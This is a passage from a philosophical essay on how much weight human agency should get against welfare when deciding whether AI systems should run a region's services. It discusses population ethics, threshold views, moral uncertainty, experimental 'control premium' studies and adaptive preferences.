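Two villages of 400 people should therefore each choose the shared plan. If they merge into a town of 800, the town should hand nearly everything to the machines, even though the merger changes nothing in any resident's life.

The idea behind a collective ceiling resembles a respectable view in population ethics. Many people think that additional people add more value when there are few than when there are many, and Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, sets out principles that capture this. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* explains that when everyone in a population is equally well off, these principles multiply their welfare by a factor that depends on the population's size. If that factor has an upper limit, the principles avoid the "repugnant conclusion"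 that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

Hurka writes about the number of people, not their agency, but one could say by analogy that the millionth self-directed life adds less than the tenth. But the analogy doesn't support the table. If the region multiplies both welfare and agency by the same population factor, the order of the plans doesn't change. The villages get contradictory advice because their agency levels off while their welfare keeps adding up. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory additive if the value of a world is the sum of what each member contributes. The table combines an additive theory of welfare with a non-additive theory of agency, and it is hard to think of a reason for treating them differently.

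*What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (Spears and Stefánsson 2024) applies two leading theories of this family to plausible figures for how many people have lived and will live. Assuming a weak version of the claim that adding good lives doesn't make things worse, both theories come out nearly the same as simply adding up welfare. A collective ceiling on the value of agency could face a similar dilemma. If the ceiling is low, billions of people have already brought the total close to it, and one more person's freedom adds almost nothing, but a ceiling high enough for that person's freedom to matter hardly limits the weight of agency.

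A collective ceiling is most plausible for people's shared influence over their civilisation. A country of 100 million doesn't govern itself ten times as much as a country of 10 million. But if each citizen gains something by belonging to a self-governing country, that value is per person. For the agency people have over their own lives, a ceiling for each person is clearly better.

### Why draw the line there?

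Floors resemble threshold (or moderate) deontology, the view in ethics that some acts are wrong in themselves but become permissible when enough is at stake. Moderate anti-paternalists apply this idea to a person's own good, and would interfere with competent adults only when doing so would spare them a sufficiently serious harm. Critics of both views ask what could justify setting the threshold at one point rather than slightly higher or lower.

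*Deontology and the Arbitrary* describes a series of cases in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. The first case has one hostage, the second has two, and so on up to 400. A moderate thinks the murder is wrong in the first case and permissible in the last, so it must become permissible at some number in between. But nothing seems to explain why that should happen at 27 hostages rather than 26, and the difference between right and wrong should not be arbitrary.

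Some moderates reply that a wise person can judge each case without a formula. The paper calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement must be based on considerations, and the moderate hasn't said how to weigh a forbidden act against its results. Others reply that there is a correct number but nobody knows it. It is unclear what further fact about the case with 27 hostages would reveal that number. Exceptions to speed limits are easier to explain. The limit exists for safety, and a driver rushing a heart patient to hospital is also acting for the sake of safety, so the reasons for and against speeding can be compared in the same terms.

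A weight is less vulnerable to this objection than a floor is. With *w* at 0.3, the AI-run plan becomes better than the shared plan once its welfare exceeds 92. At exactly 92 the plans are equally good, so the choice between them matters little when welfare is close to that point. Critics can still ask why *w* should be 0.3 and not 0.31. No one can justify so precise a choice, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because every weight from 0.125 to 0.5 supports the same plan. Critics can also deny that agency and welfare are comparable at all. But anyone who accepts the shared plan's trade-off and rejects the AI-run plan's has compared them, even without using a number.

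*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that moderates add thresholds only to escape counterexamples. The region would deserve this criticism if it chose 50 because that number excludes the AI-run plan. It could do better by defining the floor as a particular power, such as residents' power to dismiss whoever runs their services. Roughly speaking, people either have that power or they don't, and there are reasons to care about it that are unrelated to the score.

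Thresholds also produce sudden jumps in how much a person's own good counts. Feinberg protects choices that are voluntary enough, and Grill considers a person about to take her own life whose choice is very close to that standard. Just below it, the value of saving her counts in full and easily justifies stopping her. If she learns one more trivial fact and crosses the line, it counts for nothing. Feinberg does raise the standard as the danger grows, which indirectly lets a person's good override her liberty, but the jump remains. Grill also thinks that saying borderline cases have no answer does not help. He would prefer a sliding scale, on which a person's own good counts for more as her choice becomes less voluntary. This removes the jump, but anti-paternalists must then admit that her good always counts for something.

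The region could soften its floor in a similar way. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which concerns the moral standing of different beings, argues that large differences should depend on how far a being is from the threshold, not on the threshold itself. The region could subtract *c* points of welfare for every point by which agency falls short of 50. The AI-run plan, 30 points short, would then score 85 − 30*c* and lose to the shared plan whenever *c* is above one-sixth. A plan with an agency score of 49.9 would lose almost no points. But with *c* at 1, the AI-run plan wins once its welfare passes 110, so without the jump, enough welfare can again swamp agency. Anyone who wants the floor to hold however high welfare goes has to accept the jump.

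One way to avoid choosing a positive threshold is to set it at zero. The philosopher Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) argues that paternalism is not distinctively objectionable, and that intervening is permissible when it serves a person's best interest overall and wrongs nobody else. In a review of the book, Andrew I. Cohen finds the arguments compelling if all that matters is doing what the best reasons support. But he describes a smoker who would rather be free to smoke and suffer for it than live under rules that protect her. She knows she may fail, and she wants the choice to be hers. Hanna could answer that her objection can't be infinitely strong, especially when a small interference would do her a lot of good.

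Both seem partly right, which favours a limited weight. The smoker has given a reason to set *w* above zero in her own life, perhaps well above, but she hasn't shown that it has no limit. In *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (2013), Grill similarly accepts a right to autonomy but argues against making it absolute. Feinberg's version of the right holds even against interference that would increase the person's own autonomy, which Grill finds quite implausible unless the right covers fewer choices. He adds that nearly everyone weighs a young teenager's liberty against her good, and he sees no reason to stop weighing when she grows up.

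The weight may vary with the kind of interference. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, regards paternalism as a powerful but not decisive objection, and thinks a single threshold of benefit is too simple. To make a friend more frugal, someone could ask her not to buy him birthday presents, or secretly disable the advertisements that feed her compulsive spending. Disabling the advertisements interferes more deeply with how she makes decisions, so it should need a larger benefit to justify it, even if both save her the same amount. Likewise, an AI system that books the train a resident has chosen interferes less with her agency than one that steers her towards a different destination. These differences are another reason to doubt a constant *w*, and would be even if agency had no diminishing returns.

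### Choosing a plan while unsure of the weight

Few people will be certain of any of these positions. Suppose a councillor divides her confidence equally between the purely instrumental view and a constant weight of 0.4. She could average the values that the two views give each plan. Her average weight is then 0.2, so the shared plan scores 92, the AI-run plan 89 and the self-run plan 86. She therefore chooses the shared plan, even though she is only 50% confident that agency matters in itself.

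Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. It is attractive because it accounts for how much is at stake on each view. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives the example of a person who could lie to avoid a trivial embarrassment. She has two-thirds of her credence in a theory on which the lie is slightly better and one-third in a theory on which it is seriously wrong. If she averages across the two theories, she should be honest, which seems sensible.

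A problem arises if the councillor also gives a little credence to the view that agency has absolute priority. Suppose a weight of 1,000 represents that view. If she gives it just over 0.03% of her credence, her average weight rises above 0.5 and the self-run plan wins, even though she is almost certain the view is wrong. If the weight is infinite, any credence above zero is enough.

Infinite weights can also leave her with no answer. She presumably has some slight credence in the opposite view, that relieving suffering has absolute priority over everything else. Averaging could then combine infinitely good and infinitely bad values for both the AI-run and the self-run plans, which gives an undefined result. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend averaging, admit that this problem "simply breaks" the method if nobody can solve it.

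The councillor could try to avoid the problem by giving absolutism no credence. But she would have to be certain that no argument or evidence could ever make her take it seriously, which is overconfident about a view that Kant arguably held. MacAskill and his co-authors mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is some tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution there to work for moral theories too, but Baker doubts it. A popular solution is to put a ceiling on value, but the councillor can't be sure that the correct moral theory has one, and even the slightest credence in a theory without a ceiling brings the problem back.

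She could instead use only each view's ranking of the plans. Under the Borda rule, a plan gets one point under each view for every plan it beats, and those points are multiplied by her credence in that view. Suppose she has 45% credence in the instrumental view, 45% in the weight of 0.4 and 10% in absolute priority. The shared plan then gets 1.45 points, the AI-run plan 0.9 and the self-run plan 0.65. Absolute priority no longer dominates, because the self-run plan can win only if she has more than 50% credence in that view. But rankings don't measure how much better one plan is than another, so the AI-run plan would get no extra points under the instrumental view for a welfare of 8,500.

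The result of the simple Borda rule also depends on which plans are on the list. With 55% credence in the instrumental view and 45% in absolute priority, the AI-run plan wins. Adding a fourth plan with W69 and A79 makes the self-run plan win instead, even though the fourth plan is slightly worse than the self-run plan in both respects and nobody would choose it.

MacAskill and his co-authors also suggest changing how the views are compared. If both views put the same value on a point of welfare, the absolutist view dominates because it makes agency infinitely valuable. If they instead put the same value on a point of agency, the absolutist view treats welfare as almost worthless. With 10% credence in that view and 90% in the weight of 0.4, the councillor then has an effective weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and chooses the shared plan. MacAskill and his co-authors find the first comparison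 more natural, and propose dividing one's credence between the two. But if she gives any credence to the first comparison, agency becomes infinitely valuable again, and the second comparison only breaks ties. The absolutist view and the first comparison would then determine her choice even if she thought both were unlikely.

Another method rescales each view's values to have the same spread, so that views held with equal credence have equal influence. Suppose the councillor is evenly divided between the view that only welfare matters and the view that only agency does. In the regional case, the agency scores are four times as spread out as the welfare scores, so her effective weight on agency is 0.25 and the shared plan wins. Baker objects that this method doesn't account for the stakes. It would give a demanding theory about saving lives no more influence than a joke religion whose main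 teaching is to take it easy.

This can go badly wrong in the regional case, where a tenfold improvement in the AI-run plan's welfare moves the region further away from that plan. If its welfare rises from 85 to 850, the method shrinks the whole welfare scale to compensate. The 10 points of welfare between the self-run and shared plans then count for almost nothing, and the self-run plan comes first.

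Other methods don't average the theories. The councillor could act on whichever theory she finds most likely. But if she has 30% credence in the instrumental view, 25% in a constant weight, 25% in a curve and 20% in a floor, she would act on the instrumental view despite being 70% sure that agency matters in itself. She could also imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence and they bargain over the plan. One per cent of the delegates could not dictate the result, but the outcome would depend on the bargaining rules, which she would have to choose. Some philosophers hold that she should do what the true moral theory requires, but that doesn't help her decide, because she doesn't know which theory is true.

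According to *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023), any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce some pathological results, given very modest assumptions about what a moral theory is. She therefore has to choose which defect to accept. The least bad option seems to be averaging across the limited weights and giving absolutism a small, fixed share of influence, as a parliament might. This keeps the decision somewhat sensitive to the stakes without letting a tiny credence control it. The shared plan does well under this approach because it keeps most of both the available welfare and the available agency. A plan with W71 and A21 would also come second on both extreme views, but no constant weight would put it first.

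## Estimate the weight from what people give up to decide for themselves

A councillor who is unsure how much weight agency deserves could look at what people already give up for it. Suppose a woman manages her own savings of £100,000 and earns 4% a year, although a fund would earn her 5%. She gives up £1,000 a year, which might reflect how much she values deciding for herself.

But she may expect to beat the fund next year, in which case she is paying for expected profit and not for control. She may also think the fund is riskier than her own choices, or know too little about its managers to judge. An experimenter has to remove these other reasons before calling what remains a *control premium*, the share of expected payoff a person gives up to decide for herself. The Swiss surveys measured how satisfied people said they were, whereas these experiments measure what people do when control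 costs them money. The experiments' estimates of the premium range from about 5% to over 40%.

### A game that puts a price on control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports the most careful of the early attempts, and their 2013 working paper describes the experiment in detail. Students in Zurich played in pairs, with a principal who began with the right to run a project and an agent who might take it over. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and picked an effort level from 0 to 100, which was also the percentage chance of success. Effort cost points, and high effort cost disproportionately more.

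In one of the ten games, the principal earned 220 points if the project succeeded in her preferred version, 190 if it succeeded in the agent's, and 100 if it failed. An effort of 60 cost whoever ran the project 36 points.

The experimenters asked the principal for the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project. The agent had already committed to an effort level that she couldn't see. If it met her minimum, he ran the project, and otherwise she did. Her best answer was the level at which she would be equally happy keeping the project or handing it over, whatever she expected him to do. With a higher minimum, she might keep a project she would rather have handed over, and with a lower one, she might hand over a project she would rather have kept. If the experimenters had only asked whether she wanted to keep the project, her answer would have depended on how hard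 she expected the agent to work.

A principal who cared only about her average winnings would work at 60 if she kept the project. She would then have a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent worked at 40 and chose his own favourite version, she would have a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. Her minimum should therefore be 40. If she asks for 60 instead, she is treating an average of 136 points with control as equal to an average of 154 without it, so control appears to be worth 18 points to her.

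She might have other reasons for asking for 60, such as her attitude to risk or a concern for what the agent earns. The second half of the experiment dealt with these. The principals saw the gambles that their own choices had produced, in random order and with no mention of the project or of who had been in charge. For each gamble, they named the smallest certain sum they would accept instead, under rules that made it in their interest to answer truthfully. Because the same person priced both gambles, her attitude to risk affected both prices. She had treated the two gambles as equally good during the game, so if she now put a higher price on the one that came with delegation, the difference was what control had been worth to her.

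The 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more highly on average. The difference was positive for 83% of them and, on average, in all ten games. The gap in average winnings was only 7.1%. The rest probably reflects risk, since a principal who kept the project paid for her effort even when the project failed. The smaller number is the better measure of how much expected payoff people sacrificed, while 16.7% is the better guide to how much worse off they were by their own reckoning.

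Bartling and colleagues also checked some rival explanations. Principals who particularly disliked losing money did not have higher premiums. Few of them thought their own involvement would bring them luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

Five of the games were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled, and the premium people paid for control roughly doubled too. This matters for applying the result to larger decisions, because a flat premium of a franc or two would be negligible in choices about a career or a hospital.

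The premium was also higher when the principal and the agent wanted the same version of the project. Control is more useful against somebody who wants something else, but that usefulness is instrumental, and the experiment had removed it. Bartling and his co-authors suggest that people enjoy decisions less when they come at another person's expense. If the pattern holds more widely, people will still mind handing over their decisions to an AI system that wants exactly what they want. The evidence on perfect agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because the gap in average winnings could easily have been chance in the low-stakes game where both players wanted the same thing.

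### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to one quiz question or on a partner's answer to another. They had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right, so the experimenters could tell when someone chose the bet she thought was worse. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets.

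Each bet paid either $20 or nothing, whoever answered, so a dislike of risk could not favour one bet over the other. But overconfidence led people to bet on themselves more often. In the 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, whose percentages differ somewhat from the published ones, overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of the excess betting on oneself, and the control premium for the other third. An observer who saw only the bets would therefore have estimated the control premium at about three times its actual size. The same caution applies to the woman with the savings, and to most evidence from outside the laboratory, such as people who earn less by working for themselves.

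Participants also varied a good deal around the average. The most common premium in the working paper was zero. A little over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

### When the other party is a machine

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, showed participants in London two coloured shapes on each trial, one of which would win them £10. Participants could pick a shape themselves or pay an algorithm to pick. They knew the algorithm's success rate and its fee, which they owed only if it was right. The winning shape was in fact random, so participants who picked for themselves were right half the time and could expect £5 per trial.

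Delegating to the algorithm was the better choice on half of the trials, but participants did it on only 29%. They passed up a better algorithm 47% of the time and used a worse one 5% of the time. On average, they were indifferent between choosing and delegating when the algorithm offered an expected £8.15. Overconfidence explains some of their reluctance to delegate, since they thought they chose correctly about 57% of the time. Even allowing for that, the algorithm had to offer a premium of £2.50, or roughly 44%, over what they expected to earn by choosing for themselves. When the task was to avoid losing £10, the premium was £3.53.

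Participants seemed to know what they were doing, because their estimates of how often they delegated correctly were accurate on average. But 44% is probably too high as a general figure. There were only 50 participants, and their premiums varied widely. Some may have disliked paying fees, which is different from disliking a loss of control. The premium also measures the point at which they would switch to delegating, not what they actually lost. In trials where they could win money, they earned about 71p less per trial than if they had delegated whenever it paid.

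People who keep control from an algorithm could still be motivated partly by other people, if they imagine a programmer behind it. In the Zurich game, control also gave the principal power over someone else's earnings. To separate these motives, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated that game in France and Japan using three versions. In the first, principals faced a human agent. In the second, they faced a computer program whose choices affected no other person, so keeping control of the project could not satisfy a wish to dominate someone or to escape someone's interference. In the third, a program made the choices but a passive human received the agent's earnings, so the principal again had power over another person but faced no interference from one.

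The premium was between 13% and 25% in every version and both countries, and it didn't fall significantly when the program replaced the person. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the only significant motive was *self-reliance*, a desire to carry out one's own decision. They also warn that the game is abstract and demanding, and cite another experiment in which independence from other people did matter. Their program also picked its effort at random, so it was very different from a capable AI adviser. Still, the result removes one easy answer to the region's problem, which is that residents resent only being ruled by other people and so wouldn't resent a machine with no will of its own.

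### Choosing when nothing depends on it

All these methods have to estimate the instrumental value of control in money and then subtract it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, avoid the subtraction by making that value as close to zero as they can. Their participants first chose repeatedly between two lotteries. One stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The other paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal chances, and a program adjusted the larger prize until the participant liked both lotteries equally. She then said, at various prices, whether she would choose between those two lotteries herself or let another participant choose for her. Since she liked them equally, anything she paid was for making the choice herself.

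Among 1,422 people online, the average premium was 5.2%. But 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 53.8% would pay to choose. The median payment was 12 points, less than 1% of the first lottery's average payout, so most of the 5.2% comes from a minority with strong preferences. Imprecise measurement of indifference doesn't seem to explain the result, because the premium was 5.3% among the half of participants whose earlier choices were most consistent.

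When a coin toss replaced the other participant, the average payment fell by half. By contrast, in the French and Japanese experiments, the premium did not fall significantly when a program replaced the person, and in Japan it was higher with the program. Like a coin, an AI system is not a person, but it does compare the options before choosing, as a person would. These experiments do not show which similarity would matter more to people.

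The design is the cleanest of the group because people choose between things they like equally, but this removes most of what makes a decision worth having. Few people care about such choices. Someone may care much more about choosing whom to marry because she is not indifferent between the options, so the method cannot be used there. The 5.2% figure is therefore best treated as an estimate for trivial choices, and the figure for important ones could be much higher.

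### Trading control for better results from AI

Researchers have asked people directly about AI in several recent experiments. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a yearly return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or moved the money automatically. Participants marked their preference on a seven-point scale.

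Participants showed no significant preference for the human as such. Returns had a large effect on their answers, and control had a small one. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say moved it 0.5 points.

The word "small" is misleading here because the gap between the two returns was very large. If preferences rise steadily with the return, 0.5 points is worth nearly 4 percentage points of return a year, which most savers would consider a lot to give up. The same calculation for the human expert gives nearly 6. But the calculation is rough, and the main question was hypothetical. A final say also protects people from a machine that could otherwise empty their bank account without asking, so part of those 4 points reflects the value of that protection rather than the intrinsic value of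 deciding for oneself. Across three experiments, which also covered dating, Schaap and colleagues found that people weighed control against benefits differently depending on the context, which is a reason to doubt that one *w* could serve for schools, hospitals and friendships alike.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared delegation to an AI agent and to a human one in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Reluctance to use AI may therefore come less from distrust of machines than from a general wish to make one's own decisions.

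This fits the game with the computer program, but it is awkward for defenders of the self-run plan, because most residents don't run the region's hospitals or schools now. They have already handed their treatment to doctors and the budget to councillors. If people object to giving up a decision, rather than to a machine making it, then a patient loses little when an AI system replaces her surgeon. The surgeon loses a great deal, and so do the voters if they can no longer replace whoever is in charge.

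### Paying to punish people who use AI

People may also care how others get their results. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), workers counted pictures in a grid, such as frogs hidden among broccoli, and could press a button to see a language model's correct answer. A second group of 491 people, representative of the British population, then learned how often each worker had used the model. With nothing to gain, they could spend up to 40p of their own money to reduce the worker's £1 bonus, and each penny they spent destroyed 5p.

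On average they destroyed 36% of the bonus when the worker had used the model on all five tasks, and about 10% when the worker hadn't used it. The amount rose with each additional use. Workers who only said they hadn't used the model lost slightly more than workers who could be seen not to have used it, apparently because some people didn't believe them.

As in the comparison of the two villages and their bridges, the results were equal and only the process differed. Every worker had a perfect score, and people still paid to treat the workers differently. But they seem to have been judging whether the worker deserved the money. They rated heavier users of the model as lazier and less competent, and those ratings went with harsher punishment. Someone can believe that pay should depend on effort without thinking that effort is good in itself.

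The evidence is also specific to one setting. Participants had to pay about 7p to destroy 36p, the task was tedious counting, and they judged the whole range of AI use side by side, which encourages them to scale the punishment to the amount of use. People who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as use rose, so the disapproval may fade as AI becomes more familiar. While it lasts, it makes the other experiments harder to apply to real life. A clinician may give up an AI system's help to avoid her colleagues' contempt, and an observer could easily mistake her motive for a desire to decide for herself.

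### The premium in the regional case

A resident who has a welfare of 70 under the self-run plan and places a 16.7% premium on control would turn down an AI-run plan with a welfare of up to 81.7 (70 × 1.167). The AI-run plan here offers 85, so the premium doesn't justify refusing it.

Including the shared plan changes the answer. If 11.7 points of welfare offset the 60-point difference in agency between the self-run and AI-run plans, a point of agency is worth about 0.19 points of welfare. With that weight, the additive formula ranks the shared plan first at 91.7, followed by the AI-run plan at 88.9 and the self-run plan at 85.6. The premium is too small to justify choosing the self-run plan over the AI-run plan, but it does justify the shared plan, which gives up only 5 points of welfare relative to the AI-run plan to keep 40 points of agency.

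The same calculation applies to the other experiments. Ferreira and colleagues report 13% to 25% relative to the average of the two gambles. Relative to the controlled gamble, the baseline used here for the other experiments, that is about 14% to 29%.

| Experiment | Premium | Highest AI-run welfare that the self-run plan would beat | Implied *w* | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues | 5.2% | 73.6 | 0.06 | AI-run |
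| Owens and colleagues | 8% to 15% | 75.6 to 80.5 | 0.09 to 0.18 | AI-run or shared |
| Bartling and colleagues | 16.7% | 81.7 | 0.19 | Shared |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 14% to 29% | 79.7 to 90.0 | 0.16 to 0.33 | Shared |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | 44% | 101 | 0.51 | Self-run, narrowly |

Most of the range favours the shared plan, but this result depends on the table's assumptions. The table treats giving up a decision in the laboratory as equivalent to a fall in agency from 80 to 20. If it is equivalent to a fall from 100 to 0, the 16.7% premium implies a weight of 0.117, and the AI-run plan scores a third of a point higher. If the region uses the 7.1% gap in average winnings rather than the 16.7% premium, the AI-run plan scores higher under either assumption.

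Percentages also need a scale with a meaningful zero. In the Zurich game, a principal could keep 100 points by running the project with no effort. A principal who gives up 18 points for control is giving up 13% of her 136 points, but half of the 36 points that the project added. In the regional case, nobody has said what a welfare of 0 means. If the scale started 50 points lower, the residents' lives would be the same but would score 120, 130 and 135. A 16.7% premium would then be worth 20 points, and the self-run plan would comfortably beat the AI-run plan.

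### From a few francs to a way of life

Participants in Zurich earned about 75 francs for a session of two to three hours. Doubling the stakes added 18.6 points, or a little over one franct at the experiment's exchange rate, to the average premium. This is good evidence that the premium isn't a fixed amount, but we can't infer much from it about stakes as large as a career or a child's education. The premium could keep rising in proportion to the stakes, or it could shrink, since people who insist on choosing their own lottery might gladly let an expert choose their chemotherapy.

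A bigger difficulty is that each participant gave up one decision and kept all the others. A glass of water is cheap where water is plentiful, although nobody could live without any. Similarly, someone who would sell one choice for a franc might refuse to sell all her choices at any price. The premium for a single lottery measures what a little agency is worth to people who have plenty, but the AI-run plan takes most of the agency they have outside private life.

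The error could also run in the other direction. Choosing a shape is quick and carries no blame, while running a school means years of meetings and the risk of harming somebody. Many residents may find that they like the idea of control more than the work. Laboratory participants could also hand over the decision in one round and decide again in the next, so the experiments didn't measure what people would give up to avoid losing control permanently. And people who have lived with capable AI for years may come to want more control or less, which raises the separate question of whose preferences to trust.

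These experiments also didn't test what people would pay for a share in a collective decision. A participant who kept control determined her own payoff, but a voter in a region of a million people almost never determines the outcome, so her vote gives her little of what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. She may instead value belonging to a community that governs itself, and the price people pay to choose between lotteries can't measure that.

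Finally, an average premium is a poor basis for a rule that applies to everyone. More than a quarter of the online participants would pay to be spared the choice. Keeping all residents involved would burden these people, while automating everything would frustrate the larger group who want to choose. The region can let each resident decide whether to delegate decisions that can be made separately for each person, such as those about their own savings or diet. It can't do this with the school system as a whole, because residents who want to run the schools share them with residents who want to be left alone.

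### A price is not a moral weight

Economists and philosophers mean different things by "intrinsic". When Bartling and his co-authors call the value of decision rights intrinsic, they mean that people pay more for control than it earns them. Philosophers mean that something is worth having for its own sake. Paying for control doesn't show that it has this kind of value, just as paying for cigarettes or designer labels doesn't show that they do.

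People may pay to decide for themselves just because they enjoy it. If the woman with the savings enjoys picking shares, her enjoyment already counts under W. None of the experiments separates people who pay for this reason from people who pay because they think it matters that they choose. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that choice may have become rewarding because people usually choose well for themselves and because they learn from what they choose. Both explanations attribute the premium to the good results of choosing, so they fit the purely instrumental view at least as well as its rivals.

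Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. A rich man might pay £10,000 to keep a decision that a poor man could pay only £50 to keep, but the rich man's agency isn't worth two hundred times as much. A citizen who would sell her vote for £20 hasn't shown that democracy is worth £20 per person. On Rawls's view, her basic liberties are not for sale. Feinberg's view allows her to give up her own rights, but the price she would accept doesn't determine when others may take them. If payment measured moral weight, the agency of people who would pay to avoid choosing would have negative weight, and the region would improve matters by taking decisions away from them, even if they later protested.

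The experiments also leave out people who are worse off because someone else keeps control. Participants who kept a decision mostly paid for it themselves, although in the Zurich game the decision also affected the agents' earnings. A surgeon might give up a third of her salary to keep operating by hand. This would show how much the work means to her, but it would not entitle her to compromise her patients' safety.

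For these reasons, the premiums cannot set *w*, but they can help check a weight that someone has reached in another way. A councillor who sets *w* at 5 is asking residents to forgo far more welfare for agency than almost anyone in these experiments gave up for their own, and she should explain why the participants were wrong. A councillor who sets it at zero has less to explain, because she can say that people choose for themselves out of habit or for the feeling it gives them. But most participants in the best-controlled experiment gave up something to make a choice that, by their own account, could not improve what they got, and she should be willing to tell them that they gained nothing of value beyond the feeling.

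## Check whether falling demand for agency is a reliable guide

Suppose the region adopts the AI-run plan and votes on it again ten years later. At the start, residents valued a point of agency at 0.3 points of welfare, which favoured the shared plan. After ten years in which machines did nearly everything, they value it at 0.1, which favours the AI-run plan, so they sincerely vote to keep it.

People who want less agency may have tried the new arrangement and found that running things had never mattered much to them. Or they may have lost interest in running things because they stopped doing it, in which case the arrangement produced the opinion that now supports it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes the general problem. An AI system can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", which makes people's choices weaker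 evidence of what is good for them.

The same doubt applies to the self-run plan. People who have always had to run their own hospitals may have learned to value doing so. If they value agency at 0.6, the self-run plan ranks first. Each plan could therefore win a vote among the people who live under it.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave this problem its modern form in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so if welfare consists of satisfied wants, he has lost nothing. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit the available options. The fox doesn't notice the shift, which distinguishes him from someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can get.

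Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A woman who tries city life, dislikes it and goes home has learned from experience, so she will probably still prefer the village when another city job comes up. The fox has only adapted to grapes it can't reach, so it will probably want them again if somebody lowers the branch.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum give examples of severely deprived people who complained little. Sen cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They did not protest about the water until they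 learned through a government programme that their situation could be different.

These cases are good evidence that contented people can be badly off. But they differ from delegation, because poverty kept those women from clean water, while nobody stops a resident from doing her own accounts. The fox stops wanting the grapes after he loses access to them, but a resident may stop wanting to do her accounts while she still can, then forget how, and only later find that the tax office no longer accepts accounts prepared by hand.

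### Where a want came from

Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Nussbaum notes that children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the wish, and are probably better off for it. Donald Bruckner goes further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many preferences shaped by a person's options are fully rational and worth pursuing. He thinks the person's own appraisal of the preference is what matters. A man who took up chess after an injury ended his football career may be glad that he now loves chess, and it would be odd to tell him that the love isn't really his.

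Every preference also has some cause. If growing used to machines discredits a resident's wish to delegate, then growing up without them discredits her grandmother's wish to stay in charge. Dismissing only one of these preferences requires a reason besides its origin.

Serene Khader offers such a reason in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably change if she examined them under better conditions. Khader thinks such preferences are a reason to be suspicious and to talk to the person, but she warns against assuming that people who have them cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last may have reasonably decided that a quarrel with her husband's family would be worse for her than getting less food.

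Khader's account is harder to apply to the AI-run region, where residents have good hospitals, enough money and plenty of friends. Their conditions are bad for flourishing only if having little agency is itself bad for them. Nussbaum would say it is, because her list of central human capabilities includes planning one's own life and taking part in political choices. But the list already includes agency, so citing it can't settle whether agency matters. An instrumentalist would reply that Nussbaum is treating disagreement with her list as a symptom of bad conditions.

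A fair test therefore cannot assume that agency is good. Bruckner meets that condition by relying on the person's own appraisal, but ten years of delegation may have shaped that appraisal too. The best remedy is to change her circumstances for a while and ask her again.

### Losing the skill or losing the wish

Several experiments from 2026 show how quickly AI can change what people do, but most of them measure ability or habit and provide less evidence of what people want.

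*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 participants in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked through the first problems with an AI assistant that could give them the answers, while others worked alone. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

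| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / alone throughout | Skipped: after AI / alone throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

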